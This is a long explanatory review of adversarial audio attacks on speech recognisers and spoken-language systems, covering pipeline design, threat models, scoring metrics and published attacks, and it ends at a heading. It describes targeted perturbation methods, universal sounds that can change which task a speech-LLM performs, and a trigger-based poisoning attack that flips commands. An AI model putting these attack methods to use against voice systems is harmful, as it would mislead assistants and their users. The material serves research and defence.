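# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition and their effects on spoken-language understanding

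## Speech recognition, language understanding and adversarial audio

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. Spoken-language understanding (SLU) extracts what the speaker means or wants, for example that they would like a lamp switched off. Dictation and captioning need only ASR, while voice assistants such as Alexa or Siri need both. An adversarial attack on such a system deliberately changes the sound so that the system produces a wrong result, often without people nearby noticing anything unusual. Whether the attack affects only the text or also the extracted meaning depends a good deal on the system's design.

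### One command through a two-stage system

In a two-stage system, a speech recogniser transcribes a spoken command such as "turn the kitchen lights off", and a separate text-understanding model derives the request from the transcript.

The sound arrives as a waveform, a long list of measurements from the microphone. The average word in natural conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), so five words last about 1.25 seconds and, at a common rate of 16,000 samples a second, produce about 20,000 numbers. Background noise, distance or a poor microphone can introduce errors here. As a first, limited correction, software usually picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out the high frequencies. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems, describes this as a way to improve accuracy.

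The recogniser next computes acoustic features. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands, spaced to roughly imitate human hearing. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and keeps 128 numbers for each, so the kitchen command becomes about 125 frames. This calculation discards information by design, but not quite the same information that the human ear discards. Abdullah and colleagues describe a class of attacks that exploit this difference instead of targeting the neural network.

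An encoder, a neural network, then converts the frames into a sequence of vectors that summarise the sound in its context. Whisper's encoder yields one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A decoder produces text from these vectors by assigning probabilities to competing transcripts, such as "turn the kitchen lights off" and "turn the kitchen light soft". Engineers can add a language model, trained on large amounts of text alone, to rescore the candidates and favour the one people would more plausibly say. This gives the system a good chance to correct an error, but it can do harm when the more fluent candidate is wrong. Once the decoder has selected a single transcript, the text model that receives it gets no information about how close the runner-up came unless engineers also pass on the list of candidates.

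Decoders differ in how they turn sound into words. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels every short frame with either a letter or a special blank, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Frames labelled "o, o, f, blank, f, f" give "off"; without the blank they would give "of". Many labellings A lead to the same transcript Y, so its probability given the sound X is a sum over all of them, P(Y|X) = Σ_A Π_t p(a_t | h_t), where h_t is the encoder's vector for frame t. As Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, this formula makes the strong assumption that, given the encoder's output, the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at the others. A sequence-to-sequence decoder such as Whisper's instead produces the transcript piece by piece, P(Y|X) = Π_i p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, X), with each new piece depending on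 the whole recording and all the preceding output. It therefore learns a language model of its own during training. Jurafsky and Martin report that decoders of this kind are more accurate, whereas CTC needs a separate language model but can begin to output text while the speaker is still talking. Dependence on earlier words can help a decoder recognise a mumbled word, but it can also let one early mistake cause errors in later words. A third design, the transducer, keeps CTC's frame-by-frame scheme and adds a memory of the preceding output.

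The text model then assigns the transcript an intent, which is the action the command asks for, and fills in the slots, which are the details the action needs. For the kitchen command, the intent is to switch something off, and the slots hold "lights" and "kitchen". The use of these terms varies somewhat. *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of recordings that much later work relies on. In that collection, every command has three slots (action, object and location), and "intent" means the combination of all three.

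Errors from the speech recogniser pass to the text model that interprets the request, which may amplify them. Engineers commonly train this model on clean human transcripts, so it has not learned to handle recognition errors. In *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues on Amazon's Alexa team note that the recogniser often transcribes "buy the first item" as "by the first item", and that the missing letter can cause the text model to misclassify a shopping request. Other errors split a compound ("out doors") or confuse similar sounds ("call" for "coal"). The team reduced the effect of such errors by training the text model to make similar predictions for the clean transcript and the recogniser's version. This raised its request-classification score on the recogniser's output by 4.41 per cent relative to the baseline, without lowering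 its score on clean transcripts.

Many recognition errors do not need to be corrected. Dropping "the" from the kitchen command leaves the intent and slots unchanged, but replacing "off" with "on" reverses the request, even though each error affects only one word in five.

### Systems that hand on no transcript

In spoken-language understanding, an end-to-end system is one trained model that maps audio to meaning without an intermediate transcript. Speech researchers, including Prabhavalkar and colleagues, also use "end-to-end" to describe a recogniser that consists of a single neural network. Such a recogniser still outputs text, so it can serve as the first half of a two-stage system.

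Lugosch and colleagues first trained the lower layers of their model to predict phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and words. They then removed the parts that output those phonemes and words, and connected the layers beneath directly to a new module that predicts the slots. The model therefore never has to turn the kitchen command into a definite string of words. If it is unsure whether it heard "off", that uncertainty can reach the last module, together with cues such as intonation that a transcript would lose. But there is no text for an outside language model to correct or for an engineer to inspect, and the errors differ from those of a text model. In one example from Lugosch and colleagues, a model that has learned "bedroom" and "washroom" receives "bathroom". It will choose the bedroom because the words sound alike, whereas a text model with some representation of word meanings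 could have chosen the washroom.

Some end-to-end systems still identify words. *Top-Down Attention in End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, by a second Alexa group (Chen, Lu and colleagues), describes a model that recognises words and meaning together and uses the meaning it has inferred to help choose the words. On a large set of music requests, the model made 6 per cent fewer word errors than a standard end-to-end model and scored 7 per cent lower on a measure of errors in meaning. Understanding can therefore help correct recognition too, which it cannot do in a plain two-stage system.

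A speech language model joins a speech encoder to a large language model so that it can follow instructions about audio. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) treats the encoder, the adapter and the way of combining sequences as the main design choices. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes one such model, in which the encoder's output carries low-level phonetic and acoustic information. An adapter converts that output into vectors like those the language model normally receives for pieces of text. The system then joins these vectors to a written instruction, such as "transcribe the speech" or a request to answer the question in the recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) write the result as ŷ = argmax_y P(y | Enc(x), p), where ŷ is the most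 probable text y given the encoded sound Enc(x) and the instruction p.

For the kitchen command, the model might output a transcript, a translation, or an intent with its slots, depending on p. The adapter is a new source of errors because it must compress the sound into vectors that the language model can use. In Granite-Speech, one of the two models that Ma and colleagues attacked, the adapter replaces every 15 vectors from the encoder with 3. The language model may recover some of the lost information by predicting what people are likely to say. Sound and instruction enter the language model as one sequence, so adversarial audio may change which task the model performs as well as which words it recognises, a danger that older designs do not have in this form. Researchers are still studying whether the adapter's vectors amount to a hidden transcript. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*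 (2025) proposes to test this by finding the text token nearest to each vector.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

Speech recognisers make errors even when no one is attacking them. Jurafsky and Martin give rough word error rates for good systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4 per cent for clearly read audiobooks, 16.2 per cent for interviews with African American speakers, and 25.5 per cent for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Noise, distance and a dialect that was rare in the training data all raise the error rate.

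An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still take it for the original. For a recording x, the attacker searches for a perturbation δ that makes the model's output for x + δ wrong, and keeps δ small enough that a listener would not object. This search distinguishes an attack from ordinary noise. Noise is not chosen to cause errors, and listeners expect mistakes when there is a lot of it, whereas the attacker selects a faint sound that moves this particular model across a boundary between two outputs. A gap between human and machine hearing is not enough to identify an attack, since a recogniser may also fail on a regional accent that local people understand easily. A better check is to replace the perturbation with random noise of the same energy. If the errors mostly disappear, the specific shape of the perturbation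 was causing them.

Researchers disagree on what counts as adversarial audio. *Did you hear that?* (2018) requires that a person hear the altered recording and find it harmless. That excludes DolphinAttack, which sends commands to voice assistants at frequencies beyond human hearing, and "hidden voice commands", which are audible but too garbled for people to understand. Abdullah and colleagues use a broader definition, with inaudible, noise-like and clean-sounding audio as three classes. The stricter definition matters most for judging whether a victim would notice an attack, and does not matter much for studying the effect on a transcript or an intent.

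An attacker might also interfere much earlier, by slipping corrupted examples into the model's training data. Security researchers call this poisoning, and they use the term evasion for an attack on a finished model while it is in use. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. The terms can be confusing because attackers often speak of "training" or "learning" a perturbation, and they use the same mathematical methods as people who build models. When Ma and colleagues learned a 3.2-second sound to place before other people's recordings, they adjusted only the sound and left the speech language model's parameters unchanged.

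### Threat models

An attack's threat model is its set of assumptions about the attacker. The significance of a result on adversarial audio depends mostly on four of these assumptions.

Attacks differ first in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's internal parameters, as anyone can with open-source software, and can compute how a small change in the sound shifts the output. Black-box attackers cannot see the parameters, and their access to the model's output varies widely. Some can submit as many recordings as they like and read the probabilities (90 per cent "lock", 7 per cent "look"), while others get only the final transcript. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) allows no queries while the attacker prepares the sound, so the attacker must develop it on substitute recognisers. Mixed cases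 are common. Ma and colleagues needed full access to the model to develop their sound, but assume that an attacker using it can alter only the audio.

An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong output will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a specific output. Targeted attacks are generally harder, and their difficulty depends on the target. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that "lock" may be easier to turn into "clock" than into "open". In spoken-language understanding, the attacker may aim to change the transcript or the assistant's action. An untargeted attack that only deletes "the" from the kitchen command changes the transcript without affecting what the assistant does. A targeted attack may be easier when aimed at the meaning rather than the transcript, because several wordings lead to the same action. Fluent Speech Commands, for example, has 248 phrases for 31 intents, which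 gives an attacker an average of eight usable phrases per intent.

Many attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording, so the attacker needs the recording in advance and some time to work on it. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound meant to work on many recordings, including speech that nobody has uttered yet. Early versions had to line up precisely with the speech. Ma and colleagues chose a sound that the attacker plays before the speech because it avoids this problem.

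The last assumption concerns how the audio reaches the recogniser. In a digital attack, also called "over the line", the altered file goes straight to the recogniser with every sample intact. In an "over the air" attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound, and the loudspeaker, the room, other noises and the microphone each distort it before it reaches the recogniser. Telephone lines and audio compression also remove part of the signal. An attack that avoids one favourable assumption may need others. *Imperio* (2019), designed for real rooms, plays its sound through a loudspeaker and aims for a chosen transcript, but it assumes an attacker who knows every parameter of the recogniser, prepares the audio beforehand, and can compute many candidates and keep the most robust.

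## How transcription and understanding errors are scored

### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). Software compares the recogniser's output with a reference transcript of what the speaker really said, finds the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other, and divides that number by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

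Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a speaker says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the recogniser outputs "turn the kitchen lights on". That is one substitution in five words, so the WER is 20 per cent. If it outputs "turn a kitchen light off", there are two substitutions and the WER is 40 per cent. The first transcript has the lower WER, even though it is the only one that changes what the speaker asked for, because WER gives every word equal weight.

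WER can also exceed 100 per cent, because N counts only the words in the reference and a recogniser can add any number of words. An empty transcript of the kitchen command has five deletions and scores exactly 100 per cent. "Thank you for watching and see you again next week" has five substitutions and five insertions, and scores 200 per cent. A recogniser that outputs nothing therefore gets a better score than one that outputs a long, equally useless transcript. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, measured a WER of 485.7 per cent in one strongly attacked system. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of reference words, so that system must have added at least about 3.9 words for every word spoken.

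The score also depends on how researchers prepare the text. They normally remove punctuation and differences in capitals before counting errors, but differences in contractions and spelling can still affect the score. *ASR-GLUE* (Feng, Cai and colleagues, 2021) let its speakers say "can't" where the text had "cannot". Unless someone corrects the reference, a recogniser that accurately transcribes "can't" is marked wrong.

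### Damage, control and the clean baseline

An attack can ruin a transcript without producing the one the attacker wanted, so Żelasko and colleagues measure word error rate (WER) in three ways. Clean WER compares the output for unattacked audio with the true transcript. Ground-truth WER makes the same comparison for attacked audio, to measure the damage. Target WER compares the output for attacked audio with the attacker's chosen transcript, so a lower figure means the attacker came closer to the intended result.

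Żelasko and colleagues' strongest attack on Espresso, a sequence-to-sequence recogniser, gave a ground-truth WER of 102.6 per cent and a target WER of 4.0 per cent. The transcripts no longer reflected what the speaker had said and almost exactly matched the phrases the attacker had chosen. When the same altered recordings were fed to a second recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, the ground-truth WER was 81.2 per cent and the target WER was 99.5 per cent. The transcripts were still badly wrong, but the attacker had almost no control over what they said. Two other attacks, which needed less computation, also aimed to produce chosen phrases, but their target WER stayed close to 100 per cent, so the researchers treat them as attempts to put the recogniser out of service.

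Target WER should be compared with its value before the attack. If the original command is "turn the kitchen lights off" and the attacker wants "turn the kitchen lights on", a correct transcript of the original already has a target WER of 20 per cent. The same score after the attack would be no improvement, although it would be impressive if the target phrase were unrelated to the original command.

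Ground-truth WER needs a baseline too, because recognisers make mistakes on clean audio. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, attacked a recogniser whose clean WER was about 2 per cent on audiobook recordings and 26 per cent on a more varied collection. An attacked WER of 36 per cent would mean a rise of 34 percentage points on the first and 10 on the second. They report the rise when they compare the two collections. Relative increases can be even more confusing. The weakest attack that Żelasko and colleagues tried on Espresso raised its WER from 4.4 to 4.7 per cent, an increase of 7 per cent but only 0.3 percentage points.

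### Averaging over recordings

There are two common ways to average WER over a test set. Corpus WER divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, Σ E_i / Σ N_i, where E_i is the number of errors in recording i and N_i is its number of reference words. Mean sentence WER is the average of the n recordings' individual rates, (1/n) Σ (E_i / N_i). If a test set consists of a five-word command with every word wrong and a twenty-word sentence with two words wrong, the corpus WER is 7/25, or 28 per cent, and the mean sentence WER is 55 per cent.

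The way WER is averaged can substantially change the reported result. For their strongest attack, which disrupts live speech with a short burst of sound, Xie and colleagues report a corpus WER of 35.6 per cent and a mean sentence WER of 49.6 per cent from the same recordings and transcripts. The attack always covers three seconds, so it affects a larger share of a short recording than of a long one. The median WER was 93.3 per cent in recordings of 6 to 15 words, against 27.2 per cent in recordings of 16 words or more. Corpus WER is lower because it gives the long recordings more weight. On clean audio the two averages differed by less than 0.2 points, so a reader could not have predicted the gap from the clean results.

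Researchers can also score only the stretch of speech under attack. When Xie and colleagues tried the same sounds on a different recogniser, the corpus WER was 19.05 per cent, but the median WER within the attacked three seconds was 55.6 per cent. The WER within the attacked stretch is better for judging how strongly the sound disrupts recognition, and the corpus WER is better for judging how much of a speaker's message survives.

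### Scoring the meaning

Sentence error rate is the share of sentences with at least one wrong word. It is easy to interpret, but it reflects meaning no better than WER does, because both altered versions of the kitchen command count as failures, and so does a transcript that only lacks "the".

For commands, researchers can score the interpretation directly. Intent accuracy is the share of commands to which the system assigns the right intent. Scoring slots is slightly more complicated because a system can both miss slots and invent them. A slot normally counts as correct when both its type and value match the reference. Precision P is the share of the system's slots that are correct, and recall R is the share of the reference slots that the system found. Slot F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

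The table shows these scores for several transcripts of "turn the kitchen lights off", on the assumption that the text model interprets each transcript as a person would. The slots in the fourth column are the object and location, with values copied from the transcript. The slots in the last column are the action, object and location, with values from a fixed list.

| Transcript | WER | Intent correct? | Slot F1, copied words | Slot F1, fixed list |
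|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn the kitchen lights off | 0% | yes | 100% | 100% |
| turn kitchen lights off | 20% | yes | 100% | 100% |
| turn the kitchen lights on | 20% | no | 100% | 67% |
| turn a kitchen light off | 40% | yes | 50% | 100% |
| (empty) | 100% | no | 0% | 0% |

When slot values are copied words, slot F1 gives the reversed command full marks and penalises the harmless one, because "light" does not match "lights". The fixed list removes that problem. It also makes the action a slot, so the reversal lowers the score, but two correct slots out of three still looks like a fairly good result even though the assistant did the opposite of what its owner asked. Slot F1 is therefore of little use unless intent accuracy is reported with it.

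*Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure, the intent frame error rate, which is the share of individual slots, or frames, that the system gets wrong. The reversed kitchen command has a frame error rate of 33 per cent, whereas a score that requires every slot to be right counts it as a complete failure.

Answers to spoken questions usually get two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation, capitals and articles. The F1 score ignores word order and combines precision and recall, computed from the words the answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the system answers "Curie", precision is 100 per cent, recall 50 per cent and F1 67 per cent. F1 is also 67 per cent if the system answers "guilty" when the reference is "not guilty", where partial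 credit seems less fair. A system may answer wrongly because it misheard the question or because it didn't know the answer. Testing the same questions in writing helps to separate these causes.

Another approach compares the meanings of two sentences without a list of intents. A language model converts the reference and the transcript into vectors u and v. Their semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and their semantic distance is one minus this value. The score should change little when "lights" is transcribed as "light", which WER counts as an error. It may also change little when "off" is transcribed as "on", because the two commands share every other word and many models give similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Anyone using it to score commands should first check it on pairs with opposite meanings.

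Attacks on speech translation are hard to score without some comparison of meaning. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants a system to produce a chosen meaning, such as "Are you insane?", in several languages. A language may have many acceptable ways to ask that, so a word-for-word comparison with one target sentence would miss some successful attacks.

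Researchers can also use another language model to mark the answers. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked the sound of videos and had the attacked models describe what happens in each one. The judge, an open model named gpt-oss-20b, received a caption, a summary, and questions and answers about the video. It marked each description as correct or incorrect, allowing paraphrases and small omissions but not a wrong person, action or place. The researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its verdicts.

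A judge can be consistent and still measure an attack's effect poorly. Hussain and colleagues trained seven perturbations, each with a different method, and tested them on several tasks. Success rates ranged from 10 to 96 per cent on multiple-choice questions, but only from 42 to 59 per cent on the judged descriptions. One possible reason is that long descriptions often change from "correct" to "incorrect" after almost any change to the audio, so even an ineffective attack appears to succeed about four times in ten. Testing harmless noise of the same loudness would show how much of the success rate is due to the attack.

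### What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a criterion for success. Researchers use the term for rates that differ in both that criterion and the denominator.

| Criterion | Successes | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to a target | outputs identical to the attacker's chosen transcript | all trials with a chosen target |
| WER threshold | recordings whose WER, or rise in WER, reaches a stated level | all recordings tested |
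| Empty output | recordings for which the recogniser writes nothing | all recordings tested |
| Correct answer turned wrong | answers right on clean audio and wrong on attacked audio | answers right on clean audio |
| One label turned into another | commands with the original label that receive the attacker's label | all test commands with the original label |

Suppose the attacker wants "turn the kitchen lights on" and the recogniser writes "turn a kitchen light on". The attack fails by exact match, even though the lights will come on. It succeeds under a threshold of 50 per cent WER, since the recogniser got three of the five spoken words wrong, and it fails under the empty-output criterion. If the researcher scores the intent, the attack succeeds, because it replaced the correct intent with the one the attacker wanted.

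The level of a threshold can decide a study's result. Xie and colleagues count the recordings whose WER rises by at least a given amount. With their strongest attack, WER rose by at least 10 percentage points in 76.5 per cent of the audiobook recordings, but by at least 100 points in only 14.6 per cent. A low threshold is also easier to reach in short recordings. One wrong word in the kitchen command raises WER by 20 points, while a 30-word sentence needs three wrong words to reach 10. But a threshold also limits the influence of extreme cases, because a recording with a WER of 400 per cent counts once, like any other success.

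Hussain and colleagues count how many correct answers an attack turns wrong, leaving out questions that the model already got wrong on clean audio. This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from being counted as successes for the attack. But it also ignores wrong answers that become right under attack. On a set of questions about musical performances, their combined attack had a success rate of 13.8 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 80.7 to 75.0 per cent. If both figures come from the same questions, the attack made about 11 correct answers wrong and about 5 wrong answers right in every 100 questions. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of how well the system works under attack.

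The same study reports a success rate of 98.2 per cent against Whisper but does not define a successful transcript. WER rose by 97.2 points in that test, so the damage was almost certainly severe. A weaker attack in the same test had a success rate of 18.0 per cent and raised WER by 10 points, and without a definition the 18 per cent is hard to interpret. The rates may also vary between runs, since Hussain and colleagues found them sensitive to the random starting point of the search.

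In the study by Li Xinyuan and colleagues, the attacker wants commands labelled "activate" to come out as "deactivate" whenever a short car horn sounds. The denominator contains only test commands that began as "activate". This makes sense for that attacker, but a rate of 99 per cent on those commands does not mean that the horn disrupts 99 per cent of everything people say to the system. (The attack itself is a case of poisoning.)

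### What the test sets contain

Most work on transcription uses LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of English from volunteer audiobook recordings. Its transcripts are good, and its clean error rates are low enough that an attack can raise them a lot. However, it has no intents, slots or questions, and its recordings are unlike commands. Xie and colleagues found no recording shorter than six words in the part they used for testing, so the five-word kitchen command would be shorter than any of them. Studies that use LibriSpeech may also test different recordings. Xie and colleagues tested between 859 and 1,850, depending on how long the attack needed each recording to be. Żelasko and colleagues used the first 100 because their attacks and defences took so much computing. With 100 trials, a success rate near 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

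Fluent Speech Commands contains 30,043 short recordings of commands, each labelled with three slots. Without an attack, the system that Li Xinyuan and colleagues built made errors on only 0.27 per cent of the labels. This makes attacks easier to measure, because almost any error under attack results from the attack. But the dataset is repetitive, and Li Xinyuan and colleagues note that the task is not language understanding in the general sense.

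SLURP is a more demanding collection of English requests to a home assistant. It covers 18 domains, including email, music, cooking and transport, and the system must extract slot values such as names, dates and places from each sentence. Exact matching would again treat "light" and "lights" as different values, so SLURP introduces a version of slot F1 that gives partial credit for a value that is nearly right.

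ASR-GLUE covers more than commands. Feng and colleagues had three men and three women from the United States read aloud sentences from six written tests. Five of the tasks are scored by accuracy. In these, the system decides whether a film review is positive or negative, whether two questions mean the same, whether one statement follows from another (two tasks), or whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In the sixth, the system rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, and the score is the correlation with human ratings. When a task has only two possible answers in equal numbers, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, so an attack that lowers the score to 50 has destroyed all the useful information.

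Each ASR-GLUE recording comes in three versions, the original and two with added room echo and background noise, at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 10 decibels. One recogniser's WER on the film reviews rose from 18.35 per cent in the originals to 34.86 per cent at 10 decibels. All the noise is ordinary, such as ringing phones and passing cars, so ASR-GLUE can measure how recognition errors affect a text model but doesn't test deliberate attacks. Scores may also be higher than they would be in real use, because Feng and colleagues left out abbreviations, sums of money, strange names and addresses, which recognisers often get wrong and real requests may depend on.

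Test sets for spoken question answering differ in which part is spoken. In Spoken-SQuAD, a speech synthesiser reads out passages from a written reading test and the questions stay in writing, while in other sets people ask the questions aloud. A perturbation may therefore affect the passage containing the answer in one set and the question in another. Hussain and colleagues used AVQA, a multiple-choice set whose 57,335 questions concern the natural sounds and objects in videos. A successful attack on AVQA is therefore not evidence that the attack disrupts the understanding of speech.

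### How audible the perturbation is

A high WER means little if the attacker drowned out the speaker. The simplest way to limit a perturbation δ is to cap its maximum amplitude, ‖δ‖∞ = max_t |δ_t|, which is the largest change to any single sample. Samples usually lie between −1 and 1. Żelasko and colleagues tried limits from 0.0001 to 0.2, and Hussain and colleagues tried limits from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 allows a change as large as the loudest sample the recording can hold. This kind of limit is popular partly because software can enforce it by clipping the perturbation. But maximum amplitude is a poor guide to what a listener hears, since a single click and ten seconds of loud hiss may have the same maximum.

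Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes the whole perturbation into account:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

The two terms are the total energy of the speech x and of the perturbation. At 20 decibels, the limit that Xie and colleagues chose, the perturbation has one hundredth of the energy of the speech. At 0 decibels, their energies are equal. In one set of their audiobook tests, 20 decibels corresponded to a maximum amplitude of about 0.034 on average, which allows a rough comparison with the limit Żelasko and colleagues used.

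SNR depends on how much of the recording is measured. Xie and colleagues compare the perturbation with the three seconds of speech that it overlaps. If they had compared it with a whole twelve-second recording of even loudness, the same sound would have had an SNR of about 26 decibels and seemed quieter by this measure. SNR is even less useful for a sound that the attacker plays before the speech, like the one Ma and colleagues developed, because there is no speech at that moment to mask it.

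Hussain and colleagues use scale-invariant SNR, a variant that ignores changes in overall volume. It splits the attacked recording into a scaled copy of the original and a remainder, then compares their energies. They combine it with LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network trained on images to compare pictures of the two sounds' frequencies over time. A low LPIPS means that the network represents the two pictures similarly.

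The same sound can have low distortion by LPIPS and high distortion by scale-invariant SNR. Hussain and colleagues describe one attack as having low perceptual distortion, with an LPIPS of 0.08, but its scale-invariant SNR is −1.77 decibels. The added sound therefore has about 1.5 times the energy of the original audio, roughly 150 times the relative level that Xie and colleagues allow. Listeners seem very likely to notice it. They might still accept it as part of the scene, because the search began from a recording of bells, but this would not show that the distortion is small.

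Some perceptual measures rely on models of hearing. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. The strongest attack that Żelasko and colleagues tested is designed to hide its perturbation beneath the speech in this way. PESQ, a standard developed for telephone networks, compares a degraded recording with the original and predicts how people would rate its quality. Its designers had distortions from calls in mind, so its predictions may be less reliable for adversarial audio.

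Listeners provide the most direct evidence, but the result depends on the task. They can try to tell the altered recording from the original after hearing both, write down the words they hear, or listen to the altered version alone and say whether anything seems wrong. The first test is the hardest for an attacker to pass, and the third is usually closest to a victim's situation. A listener may notice a faint hiss but still write down every word correctly and assume the microphone caused it.

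## How attacks corrupt a transcript

An attacker searching for a perturbation needs to measure whether each small change in the sound helps. WER is a poor guide, because it stays the same until a word changes and then jumps. Attackers instead use the loss, the quantity that engineers reduce when they train a recogniser. For a recording x and a transcript y, the loss is usually

L(x, y) = −log P(y | x)

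If an added sound lowers the probability the recogniser gives "turn the kitchen lights off" from 90 to 10 per cent, the loss on that transcript rises from about 0.1 to 2.3.

An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on the true transcript y, within a limit ε on the change to any sample:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attack reduces the loss on a transcript t of the attacker's choosing:

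minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Some researchers limit the SNR instead of the maximum amplitude. Under either limit, an attack may not produce the result the attacker wanted. It can raise the loss on the true transcript without changing any words in the output, or make the attacker's chosen transcript a thousand times more probable but still less probable than another.

### One step or many

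A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss. For the kitchen command, the gradient is a list of about 20,000 numbers, one for each audio sample. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that sample's value increased slightly.

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every sample up or down by the full amount ε, in whichever direction helps the attacker. This is quick, but a direction that helps at first may stop helping as the recording changes. Projected gradient descent makes a smaller change, computes a new gradient for the altered recording, and repeats, trimming the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. It takes longer but usually does more damage.

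The difference matters most for targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the two approaches on DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. At first, the one-step direction reduced the loss on the target phrase faster than the direction of a perturbation already known to work. But the loss soon levelled off, still far too high for the recogniser to produce the phrase. They attribute this to the acoustic feature calculation and the network's depth, which make the loss highly nonlinear in the audio input. A single step could still cause some error, so it was enough for an untargeted attack.

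### Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner removed that restriction with an iterative attack that used full knowledge of the model, DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. An attempt counted as a success only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly, and all 1,000 succeeded.

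On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below that of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of the amplitude. This figure compares peaks, so it is not a signal-to-noise ratio. For 95 per cent of the perturbations, it was between 15 and 45 decibels. Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 decibels more perturbation, while longer original recordings were easier to attack.

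Carlini and Wagner suggest that a longer recording gives the attack more sounds to use, so it can silence those it doesn't need and keep a sequence close to the target. Their results for silence fit this explanation. A perturbation more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech was enough to make DeepSpeech output nothing, while making it transcribe classical music as sentences required one only 20 decibels quieter than the music.

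Changing the loss function also made the attack quieter. The ordinary loss keeps rewarding the attack for raising a letter's probability after that letter is already the most probable, which wastes part of the loudness allowance. A loss without this reward lowered the perturbations' average peak to 38 decibels below the speech. However, these quieter perturbations only worked reliably when the decoder took the most probable label at each frame. When the decoder compared several candidate transcripts, its output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly.

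The attack was fragile in other ways too. Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary recordings destroyed the attacker's phrase. Perturbations had to be about 10 decibels louder to survive such noise, and about 15 decibels louder to survive MP3 compression. None worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to make attacks both harder to hear and able to survive playback. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser with a sequence-to-sequence decoder, and again had full access to it. To hide the perturbation by auditory masking, they first searched for a fairly small one that produced the target sentence, then reshaped it until the speech masked it at each frequency.

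Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attacker intended when the audio was fed into it directly. But it transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the sentences in the unaltered recordings without an error, despite a WER of just 4.47 per cent.

Qin and colleagues tested the masking on 80 listeners recruited online. When listeners heard one recording at a time, they reported background noise in 19 per cent of the clean recordings, 23 per cent of the masked ones and 66 per cent of those made with the 2018 method. The difference between the clean and masked recordings was not statistically significant. But when asked which of two recordings sounded more natural, listeners chose the clean one over the masked one 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

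To test playback, the researchers simulated rooms with different sizes and amounts of echo. They developed perturbations on 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them on 100 others. The masked perturbations failed every time, as did those made with the 2018 method. Perturbations designed to survive echo produced the exact target sentence in 63 to 65 per cent of trials, depending on how loud they were. When the researchers also tried to mask these perturbations, the rate dropped to about 50 per cent, and listeners still heard noise in 83 per cent of the recordings, compared with 6 per cent of the clean ones in the same test. The attack therefore combined a 100 per cent success rate with near-inaudible sound only in digital files, and making it work in simulated rooms lowered the success rate and made the noise much easier to hear.

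Even the perturbations that worked with simulated echo did not fully work when played in a real room. Qin and colleagues cite other attacks from the same period that worked in real playback, but these either produced phrases of only two or three words or added much more noise.

### Disruption without control

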